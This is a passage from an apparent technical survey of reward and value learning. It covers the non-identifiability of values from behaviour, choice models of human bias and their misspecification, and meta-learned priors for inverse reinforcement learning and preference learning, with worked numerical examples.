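Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising slow programs would not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer than the policy itself, or the greedy one. The greedy planner tries every possible action and runs the person's whole policy each time, which would seem to make it slow, but they say it can be just as fast if it may read the reward function's source code. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and penalising only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard pairs, but would still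 allow mixtures of them, such as treating the person as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

These replies cover only measures based on programs. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the argument informally. Rohin Shah, introducing it, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every technique for keeping a learned model simple, but he thought the proof suggested that those techniques would fail too.

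In the comments on that essay, one reader argued that a few obvious constraints would be enough. The reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, although stabbing oneself was also possible, and thought this was enough to rule out the anti-rational reading. The reader proposed choosing the planner and reward that together predict behaviour, with a bonus if the reward also rates what people do above what they don't do, and a penalty for complexity. Armstrong answered that any particular wrong pair is easy to exclude, but that very many others simpler than the true one remain. Excluding them all would in effect require the designer to write the answer by hand.

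Both sides agree that the learner needs assumptions but disagree about how many. Neither tested the proposal. The proposal would probably work for the sandwich and for most people who eat cake. It would do worse with someone trying to give up cake, because the bonus goes to reward functions that rate people's actual behavior highly.

Another idea is to examine the person's reasoning as well as their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house and calls, staying in the hand to compare cards. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has judged from his confident manner that he will probably win. Her action is the same in both cases but her reasoning is different, so someone who could read her reasoning would know what she wanted. However, they would first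 have to know which brain activity represents "chance of winning", and working that out also requires assumptions.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone isn't enough and proposes also collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known. Researchers in an earlier driving study had estimated drivers' skill by using the fact that hitting obstacles is bad. A learner could use such tasks to learn how rewards relate to behaviour, then apply this elsewhere. This is a practical way to supply the missing assumption, but it depends on somebody knowing the rewards in the training tasks and on people making the same kinds of mistakes in everyday life as in those tasks.

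### Why asking doesn't escape the theorem

Asking people what they value doesn't solve the problem, because a policy covers everything a person does, including what they say. Suppose the cake eater says, "I wish I could stop." Most listeners would conclude that eating the cake is a mistake. But all three pairs predict these exact words. Under the indifferent pair, the person says them out of habit. Under the greedy pair, saying them has a reward of 1, and under the anti-greedy pair, saying them is the worst available action. The pairs would predict "I am not anti-rational" just as well.

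The sentence becomes evidence once the learner assumes that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. Nearly everyone makes this assumption, and it is sensible, but no amount of behaviour could establish it. It is therefore a normative assumption about what counts as a person's value or mistake.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for archives of messages and other records. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same archive with the same probability, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any procedure that works only from the archive chooses between the actions with the same probabilities in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't help, but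 reliable statements of preference, interventions, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible would.

People's statements about their own values aren't always reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change them. In everyday life, listeners still often agree about what somebody wants and where that person is going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. They suggest looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let a machine infer the rest.

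### What simplicity saves once the choice model is fixed

A choice model is an assumption of this kind, and a stronger one lets an observer learn more about a person's values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning and whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero. In general, an observer can learn only this person's favourite action in each situation. If the person ends up always choosing cake over fruit and cheese, the observer may never find out whether they prefer fruit to cheese. If they instead sometimes choose worse options but choose better ones more often, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the observer can learn the rest of the ranking from how often they choose each option.

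With a choice model in place, simplicity becomes very useful. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features, of which only $k$ have weights other than zero. Someone choosing a phone might care about the price, the camera and the interface, and about none of its other attributes. Without this assumption, the lowest error that any method can guarantee after $n$ comparisons is proportional to $d/n$. With it, the error falls to

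$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $d$ is 1,000 and $k\log(d/k)$ is about 46. If the constants in the two formulas were equal, the learner would need about 1/22 as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

The method that reaches this limit has to consider more than $10^{23}$ possible sets of 10 features. Yao and colleagues therefore also analyse a practical alternative that penalises the total size of the weights, which is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Under an additional condition on the comparisons, its error is at most proportional to $k \log d / n$, which is nearly as good. In their experiments on artificial data and on comparisons of chatbot responses, methods that exploited sparsity beat the usual ones.

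Assuming smoothness, as the Ising prior for adventure games does, also reduces the feedback a learner needs, because what it learns about one state is evidence about similar ones.

But none of these properties helps to separate values from mistakes. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the reward just as sparse and just as smooth. Assuming sparsity can help a learner infer that only the price, the camera and the interface matter. The learner can infer that the buyer likes low prices only because the choice model includes the assumption that people tend to choose what they like.

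### Do human values pass through a bottleneck?

A 2026 essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, makes a much stronger claim for simplicity, arguing that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation by routing it through a small number of channels in the brain. On this view, people's inconsistency, which others see as an obstacle to learning their values, is an expected result of the detail lost in compression.

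The main evidence is a calculation with a formula that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. For a reward with $k$ features, it gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for a learner to do nearly as well as the expert:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how far ahead rewards count, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall and $\delta$ is the risk of exceeding it. With the essay's values of 0.1 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.05 for $\delta$, the formula gives:

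| How far ahead rewards count | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that learning complex values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, which would be hopeless, but that a bottleneck would cut this number by a factor of about 200.

The formula doesn't justify "at least", because Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, and fewer may do. The essay describes a shortfall of 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but total reward over 100 steps can reach 100 in their set-up, so 0.1 is a thousandth of that. A 10% tolerance would be a shortfall of 10, which would reduce the 21 billion demonstrations to about 2 million. The guarantee is also about performing as well as the expert, which a learner can do without knowing what the expert values.

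Practical evidence supports this. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that inferred travellers' route preferences by fitting 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A very large model clearly doesn't make reward learning hopeless, although parameters aren't the same as the features in the formula, and routes are only a small part of what people care about.

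The essay's other evidence comes from language models. In one experiment, four components of a model's internal activity, holding about 15% of the variation, reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. A commenter objected that this is weak evidence about how complicated values are. A model may have a single direction in its internal activity for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains the knowledge it refers to.

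The same commenter doubted that a genetic bottleneck would keep values simple. Even if the brain's built-in reward signals are simple, people learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience. The learning process also favours simplicity, so a bottleneck may not be needed to explain whatever simplicity there is.

The essay proposes a way to test whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of a person's answers should improve quickly up to about 150 comparisons and slowly after that. This result would help designers decide how many questions to ask. Reward models that describe each person by a few weights are already based on a similar assumption.

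### Inferring values from other values

If human values had few dimensions, they would be easier to learn from people's choices, but people also care about many things they never get to choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never shown this preference, yet anyone can predict it, even for a stranger, because a scorpion threatens the stranger's health. The paper argues that machines could make the same kind of prediction by inferring some values from others.

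In his proposal, the value of an outcome $o$ is whatever it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. If having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0, a vaccine she believes lowers her risk from 20% to 8% is worth −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2 to her. If she believes she is already immune, the vaccine is worth nothing to her.

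An ordinary IRL system might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will wash her hands or avoid a colleague with a cough. A system that had inferred her wish to avoid flu could predict both without further feedback from her. This could greatly reduce the feedback needed, and it would help most with new technologies and disasters, where there are no past choices to learn from. So far, de Font-Reaulx supports this approach with an argument and a formula but reports no experiment.

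The approach needs to know what people believe as well as what they value. In his own example, a shopper named Ben picks up a can of anchovies. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies would show that he made a mistake, but the learner would have to get that knowledge from somewhere. The approach also assumes that people's values follow from their more basic values and their beliefs about cause and effect. This again assumes rationality, now in how values fit together, so the theorem about planners applies here too. For example, Miriam's trip to the clinic is also consistent with her loving injections.

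De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about false beliefs. If someone smokes because they wrongly think it is harmless, a machine could respect either the preference they have or the one they would have if they knew the facts.

The cake eater poses a harder problem, because their beliefs may be correct. Suppose they value their health and know that eating cake every evening is bad for it. Their other values suggest that they are better off without the cake, while their behaviour suggests that they want it. The formula fits both interpretations, since $r(o)$ can assign any value to the taste of cake. They are choosing well every evening if the taste is worth more to them than the harm to their health, and repeating a mistake if it is worth less.

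## Assumptions about how choices reveal values

Whether the cake eater loves cake or has a weakness for it depends on which of their choices count as mistakes. Designers decide this when they pick a choice model, usually one of a few standard ones.

The strictest model is optimal choice, in which people always take an action with the highest expected reward. Under this model, if the cake eater accepts cake nine evenings out of ten and declines it on the tenth for no visible reason, the learner has to conclude that they don't care either way.

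Noisy-rational choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, is the $e^{\alpha Q}$ rule from Ramachandran and Amir's method. Its rationality parameter $\alpha$ is zero for someone who acts at random and grows as choices become more reliable. Under this model, the cake eater likes cake, and the tenth evening was a slip. The difference in reward is about 2.2 if $\alpha$ is 1, and half that if $\alpha$ is 2. The model treats all slips as random, with those that lose more reward being less likely.

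A designer can instead model a particular bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward that arrives after a delay $d$ by $1 + kd$. If $k$ is 1 per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is discounted to $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. The model treats the undiscounted reward as what the person values and the preference for sooner rewards as an error.

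In one simulation by Evans and colleagues, someone ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise. The model with discounting gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe and had twice given in to temptation on the way. That probability rose when the researchers assumed less random noise, so it depended partly on the prior over noise. Human judges also favoured temptation as the explanation for similar behaviour, though they had already seen evidence that the person preferred the cafe. This agreement shows that the model's assumptions about temptation match people's everyday ones, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are correct.

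### One student and two opposite conclusions

Suppose a student has a report to write. Every Monday they plan to work on it that Friday and Saturday evening, but on both evenings they watch a film instead. A film is enjoyable immediately, while the benefit of working on the report comes later. The reward learner starts with two equally probable reward functions. In one, an evening's work is worth 6 and a film 4, and in the other the numbers are swapped.

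A noisy-rational learner with $\alpha = 1$ ignores the delay. A second learner uses the same noise but assumes that the student gives everything after today half its value. This halves the value of both options on Monday, but only that of the report on Friday and Saturday. The numbers in the table are invented, and Monday's plan counts as one choice.

| Learner | Choice | Probability if the report is worth more | Probability if films are worth more |
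|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | Monday: report | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Noisy-rational | Each evening: film | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Present-biased | Monday: report | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Present-biased | Each evening: film | 0.73 | 0.98 |

After one week, the noisy-rational learner assigns 88% probability to films being worth more, while the present-bias learner assigns 60% to the report being worth more. After ten identical weeks, these probabilities rise to nearly 100% and 98% respectively, so more data of this kind only strengthens their opposing conclusions.

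The present-bias model treats the student's preference on Monday as their real one. But the student could instead be making the mistake on Monday, by forgetting how tired they will be on Friday. A model of that bias would again imply that the student prefers films.

If it had seen only the evenings and not the Monday plans, the second learner would also have favoured films, with 64% probability after one week and over 99% after ten.

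Sometimes even an observer who knows about the bias can't tell what someone prefers. In an example from *Getting Rational Now or Later*, someone has to miss one of four weekly films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and the person gives future losses half weight. In the first week, they compare losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which they count as only 2.5, so they wait. They reason the same way every week and end up missing the best film. An observer who assumed optimal choice would infer that the last film was the worst. But this person would also have waited if the values had run 13, 8, 5, 3, so even an observer who knew about the bias couldn't use these choices to tell the two orders apart.

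Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved a more general result about tasks with deadlines, such as filing taxes. People may delay because of present bias, or because they sensibly hope for a less busy day. Even if an observer knows the exact probability that someone finishes on each day, any degree of present bias can explain those probabilities, given a suitable distribution of costs and benefits, as long as they never fall as the deadline approaches. This holds whether people fully foresee their bias or don't foresee it at all. In one example, the person had no present bias, but analysts who assumed the wrong shape for that distribution, even with the correct mean and variance, would estimate that the person counted the future at between 56% and 82% of its value.

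### When the choice model is slightly wrong

No choice model describes people exactly, so designers need to know how much error a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studied this for learners with unlimited data. For these learners, a wrong rationality parameter is harmless because it rescales the inferred rewards without changing the ranking of policies. It matters when there are only a few answers, because a learner that overestimates a person's reliability will update too much on each one.

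The follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how far apart two reward functions are, from 0 if they rank all policies in the same order to 1 if they are opposites. It gives the exact condition under which a noisy-rational learner is sure to end up within a chosen distance of the true reward. The condition is that the person behaves exactly like a noisy-rational person whose reward is within that distance of their own. The learner can therefore tolerate a bias that has the same effect as a slight change of taste, but not the student's broken plans, which no slight change of taste would produce.

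Skalse and Abate proved that for any choice model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small departure from the model's predictions can make the inferred reward almost opposite to the true one. This can happen when two options are nearly tied. If someone picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, a tiny shift in their choices makes coffee the inferred favourite, and the measure of distance between rewards ignores how weak the preference was. If the person really is almost indifferent, serving the wrong drink does them little harm.

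Any error in the discount rate also removes the guarantee, and the inferred reward can then be about 0.5 away from the truth. Suppose the learner discounts rewards by 2% per step of delay, but the owner discounts them by 1%. The learner might infer a reward of 980 for picking up the novel, −20 for each step of holding it and −1,000 for putting it down. If the owner puts it straight back, the learner calculates a total of 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so the owner's behaviour can't rule out these rewards. At the owner's true rate the total is 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10, so a robot planning at that rate would avoid touching the novel. If all three rewards were ten times larger, the total would be −100.

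Rewards this large are implausible, and a prior that excluded them would limit the damage. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions in this way, but note that the designer must be careful not to exclude the true one. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee, but don't show that typical errors are this large. Still, published estimates of how people discount the future vary a lot, so designers should expect to get the discount rate somewhat wrong. The same result holds for mistakes about how the world works, such as how often a vase on the edge of a shelf falls.

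Assuming hyperbolic rather than exponential discounting makes the model more realistic. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't learn enough about a hyperbolic discounter's reward to identify the best policy for them.

### Options the person never noticed

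A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shopper never notices a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew the shopper had noticed only one bag, it would learn nothing from the purchase, because every reward function predicts that someone with one option will take it.

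In the simulations, a person showed a robot a path across a grid with patches of lava. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned, on average, than a robot that knew which paths the person had considered. A negative number means the robot happened to earn more by assuming the wrong set of paths.

| Robot's list of paths | Did the person consider the best path? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
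| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | 0.00 |
| Some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row. The 2.06 comes from 24 trials and was raised a lot by a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. In the most harmful cases, the person picks the better of two bad paths, but that path is the worst one on the robot's list. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long paths.

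Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards long lists of options. This makes the disasters less likely, though it wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long.

### Learning the biases from data

A known bias can make someone's choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which one is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

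Designers usually don't know which biases a person has. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn them by training a neural network to reproduce how simulated people planned. The researchers still had to assume that a person plans in the same way on every task. They also had to either know the rewards for some tasks or assume that people plan almost optimally, because behaviour alone isn't enough to tell values from mistakes. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss in performance outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

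### Answers given with limited attention

People who compare chatbot responses have little time, and some differences are harder to spot than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\beta$ is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and $\eta$ is a bias unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of picking the first response. Both can vary from pair to pair. The reward is the value the person would assign after careful thought, so overlooking something counts as an error.

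An even split of votes can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as near-ties. If the learner favors the wrong response, it does little harm in the first case but can do a lot in the second.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, which makes their difference easy to see, and 88% of people prefer B. A has a different layout, and only 60% prefer it to B or to C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about 1.0 and B about 1.1, so B ranks first. More votes would only increase the learner's confidence in this ranking.

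Low attention also increases the amount of feedback needed. When differences are hard to see, halving attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of comparisons needed to tell which response is better. If $\beta$ and $\eta$ can take any values for each pair, every possible reward function fits the votes.

Response times can provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits about how much closer one bar was than the other, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This was a test of eyesight, so it doesn't show how well response times would work when people judge chatbot responses.

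### Preferences that no reward function fits

Most choice models in reward learning assume that a reward function exists. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that the log-odds around any loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, must add up to zero. Xing checked this with 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from pairs of chatbots. Any set of scores would leave at least 4.2% of the pattern in the votes unexplained, while chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess was statistically significant but small. It might come from uneven attention, or from combining the votes of people who wanted different things.

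Combining votes can produce a loop even if every voter is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majority preferences.

Dong, Yu and Poupart show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) that this problem depends on how much detail a reward model can represent. If its features don't distinguish A from C, it has to score them equally, which removes the loop but also loses a real difference between the responses. With more detailed features, the model can tell them apart, but there are more loops that it can't fit. In experiments with people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

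## Learning a prior from a family of earlier tasks

A robot that has tidied its owner's kitchen, study and hallway can use what it inferred there about the owner's wishes as its prior for the living room. The designer then has to decide which earlier tasks are similar enough to learn from, instead of guessing which rewards are likely.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, set this up as a hierarchical model with two levels. At the lower level, every task $m$ has its own reward function $R_m$, which the learner infers from demonstrations $D_m$. At the upper level, a single distribution $\psi$ generates all of these reward functions:

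$$\psi \sim \eta, \qquad R_m \sim \psi, \qquad D_m \sim P(D_m \mid R_m)$$

The learner doesn't know $\psi$ at first. Each task's demonstrations are evidence about that task's reward, and the rewards together are evidence about $\psi$. After enough tasks, the learner has a good estimate of which rewards are common, and it uses this estimate as its prior for the next task. The designer still has to supply the hyperprior $\eta$, which gives a probability to each possible $\psi$ and which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say "we select ourselves". Evidence from many tasks can outweigh a poor hyperprior, unless the hyperprior rules out the true distribution altogether, whereas a hand-written prior for a single task can be corrected only by that task's feedback.

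One of their simulations had 20 tasks, with one 50-step demonstration of each. The hierarchical learner's policies lost less reward than those of a learner that assumed one reward function for all the tasks, and the difference grew with the number of tasks. The researchers had generated the rewards from the same kind of two-level model that the hierarchical learner assumes, so the simulation shows that the method can recover a family of rewards where one exists. It does not show that the things people want from a robot form such a family.

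### How much the earlier tasks count

The weight that the earlier rooms deserve depends on how much they differ from one another. Suppose the only unknown is how strongly the owner wants things in view, and that this has a different value $w$ in each room. Across rooms, $w$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. In the living room the robot makes $n$ direct observations of $w$, which is simpler than real feedback. Each has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and their average is $\bar y$. The robot's best estimate is then

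$$\hat w = B\mu + (1-B)\,\bar y, \qquad B = \frac{1}{1+n\tau^2}$$

where $B$ is the weight on the earlier rooms. The table gives the result after four observations if the earlier rooms averaged 0 and the observations in the living room average 2.

| Variance across rooms | Weight on the earlier rooms | Estimate for the living room | Observations that would count as much as the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
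| 0.04 | 86% | 0.28 | 25 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.6 | 1 |

If the living room does belong to the family with a variance of 0.04, the prior cuts the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.034. Without the prior, that reduction would take 25 more observations. With a variance of 1, the error falls only to 0.20.

But suppose the owner is relaxed about the other rooms and has a weight of 2 for the living room. The narrow prior then gives an expected squared error of 2.98, about twelve times as large as with no prior. This is negative transfer, where a prior from elsewhere makes learning worse. In this example, the narrow prior helps as long as the living room's weight is within about 0.57 of the earlier average, or nearly three of the prior's standard deviations.

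The robot also has to estimate the variance from the earlier rooms, and a few rooms give a poor estimate. If the true variance is 1 and the robot has tidied only two rooms, there is a 16% chance that their weights are close enough to give an estimate of 0.04 or less, even if the robot knows both weights exactly. A fully Bayesian learner is partly protected because it keeps probabilities over all possible variances instead of settling on one. With only two rooms, though, those probabilities come largely from the hyperprior.

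### Starting weights that act as a prior

Nobody can write down a sensible distribution over the weights of a neural network that computes rewards from camera images. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a good set of starting weights instead. Their method, MandRIL, is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks in order to learn new ones quickly. It repeats the following steps:

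1. Take a few demonstrations of one earlier task.
2. Calculate how often a noisy-rational person with the current reward function would visit each state, and compare this with how often the demonstrator did.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the reward of states that the demonstrator visited more often than predicted, and lower it for states visited less often. This is the inner update.
4. Check how well the adjusted reward explains other demonstrations of the same task, which the inner update didn't use.
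5. Go back to the starting weights and change them so that the inner update would have done better on that check. This is the outer update.

If $\theta$ stands for the starting weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $L$ for how badly a reward explains some demonstrations, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

A few small steps from $\theta$ must lead to a good reward for any of the tasks, but the reward at $\theta$ itself may suit none of them. On a new task, the learner starts at $\theta$ and makes only the inner update.

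This works like a prior because a learner that takes a few small gradient steps can't get far from where it started. In the living room example, one step with a step size of 1/29 leaves 86% of the weight on the starting point, exactly as a prior variance of 0.04 does. Eleven steps leave about 20%, as a prior variance of 1 does. The starting point acts as the prior mean, and the size and number of steps set the prior variance.

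Xu and colleagues note that the match with a Gaussian prior is exact only when the log-likelihood is a quadratic function of the weights. They call it a coarse approximation for a deep network. They found that results on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps, even when training had used a single inner step. Under the Gaussian interpretation, a wider prior than the one used in training worked better.

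MandRIL was tested in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to a place or fetch an object and carry it somewhere. After training on 1,004 tasks, MandRIL received five demonstrations of each new task. The table compares its success rate with the rates from two other starting points. "Plain pretraining" fits one reward to all the earlier tasks at once and then adjusts it to the new task.

| Starting weights | Fetch and carry | Go to a place | All tasks, familiar houses | All tasks, new houses |
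|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretraining | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 82.6% |

MandRIL's overall rate of 77.3% for familiar houses is hard to reconcile with the two figures to its left. In the other rows, the overall rate is about halfway between the rates for the two kinds of task, which for MandRIL would be 71.5%. Its advantage over random weights may therefore be nearer 6 points than 12. This advantage is largest on the harder fetch-and-carry tasks. Before seeing any demonstrations of the new task, MandRIL succeeded only 20.7% of the time, so most of its success depended on the new feedback.

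Plain pretraining did worse than random weights, although it used the same earlier tasks as MandRIL. It also did worse in SpriteWorld, a second test in which the agent crosses a map to reach one of three figures from the video game StarCraft while avoiding the other two. Pretraining may have done harm because a figure could be the goal in one task and an obstacle in another. A reward that fits the average task would then treat most figures as obstacles, including the new goal. MandRIL did much better with a handful of demonstrations, but learning from random weights caught up at about 20.

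### Fewer questions for each new task

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied the same inner and outer updates to comparisons. Their reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which of two short clips of a robot someone would prefer. They pretrained it on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and closing windows, and tested it on six others. PEBBLE, an earlier method without a prior, had needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's comparisons on each task, Hejna and Sadigh's robot reached a success rate near 100% on almost all six, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that few.

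Whenever new answers arrive, the method resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and trains it again on all the answers so far. A version that continued training from its latest weights did worse. Resetting preserves the original prior, so each update combines that prior with the full set of answers.

The method saved comparisons on each new task only after pretraining on 1.5 million of them. Each of the ten pretraining tasks had 25 variations, with 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program answered these, and the comparisons for the six new tasks, using Meta-World's own reward functions. If people had answered the 1.5 million, and every new task saved as many comparisons as opening a drawer did, it would have taken about 63 new tasks to make up for pretraining. A prior of this kind saves human effort if the earlier data already exist or take almost no effort to collect.

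Hejna and Sadigh also ran small tests with people. One experienced user trained robots on four tasks, and three others tried one of them, in which a robot arm reaches for an unmarked point. On that task, each person gave 48 answers per method, and the pretrained model did better for all four users. Its results got worse once fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

PEBBLE failed completely at closing a window but made real progress on another of the four tasks, closing a door. Hejna and Sadigh think this is likely because a robot can shut a door by slamming its arm into it, while their prior encouraged it to grasp the handle first. They count this as a case where pretraining constrained the reward too much, though some users might not want the door slammed. Either way, the prior favored a way of closing doors that the user hadn't asked for.

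### What if the new task isn't like the old ones?

These methods all assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. *InterReal* (2026), a paper on learning human-object interaction skills by imitation, still lists this assumption among the premises of meta-learning.

Methods that don't use starting weights as the prior also make this assumption. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) represents each task by a context variable $m$, which might encode where the goal is. One network infers $m$ from a single demonstration, and another computes the reward given $m$. The training demonstrations don't need to be labeled by task. The prior is a distribution $p(m)$, and the new task has to come from it. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025)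 extends the idea to large populations of interacting agents and has the same requirement.

Researchers have tested whether inferred rewards still work when the environment changes. Yu and colleagues showed their learner one demonstration of a route to a new goal in a maze, then moved a barrier to block that route. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, not far below the expert's −5.4, while agents that imitated the demonstration scored about −29. The learner had inferred the destination as well as the route, but every training task had also involved reaching a point in the maze. MandRIL's tests with unfamiliar houses and StarCraft figures likewise changed the agent's observations but not the kinds of goals it might be given.

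A newer method, presented in *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), handles more varied goals. It trains a network to classify whether an action fits the task shown in a demonstration, using actions from other tasks as negative examples. A second part of the reward guides the robot back towards demonstrated situations when it strays. With 2 to 25 demonstrations of each new task, the robot succeeded 81.2% of the time on average across nine tasks. The success rate with Yu and colleagues' method was 11.0%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to meta-training being too resource-intensive for a limited budget.

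One of the nine tasks was opening a drawer, and Liu and Zhang drew the earlier tasks from a pool that included closing one. Five demonstrations were enough for 94.1% success. So an earlier task with the opposite goal needn't do harm if the new demonstrations make the goal clear. In block stacking, increasing the number of earlier tasks from two to four improved the results, but increasing it from four to eight hardly helped. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the method no longer had a clear advantage over learners that didn't use the earlier tasks.

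Liu and Zhang's method needs earlier demonstrations from the same robot in the same kind of environment. The reward it learns also can't train a second robot from scratch, because that reward develops together with the first robot's behaviour. The robot's success rate therefore measures how well it learned the task, and is little evidence of whether the reward would work elsewhere.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no feedback on the new task. It collects 100 human comparisons between pairs of clips on each of up to three earlier tasks. The system represents each pair by the difference between its clips, matches pairs from the new task to similar pairs from earlier ones, and copies the answers. It gives a copied answer less weight if the matches disagree or if the new pair is unlike anything in the earlier data. In simulation, this method did as well as or better than learning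 from correct answers about the new task.

Moving to a different robot lowered the success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues used only one earlier task, the result depended on which one they chose. They also tested Hejna and Sadigh's method on the same small set of earlier comparisons, plus 100 human answers about the new task, and it did poorly. A meta-learned prior seems to need far more data from earlier tasks.

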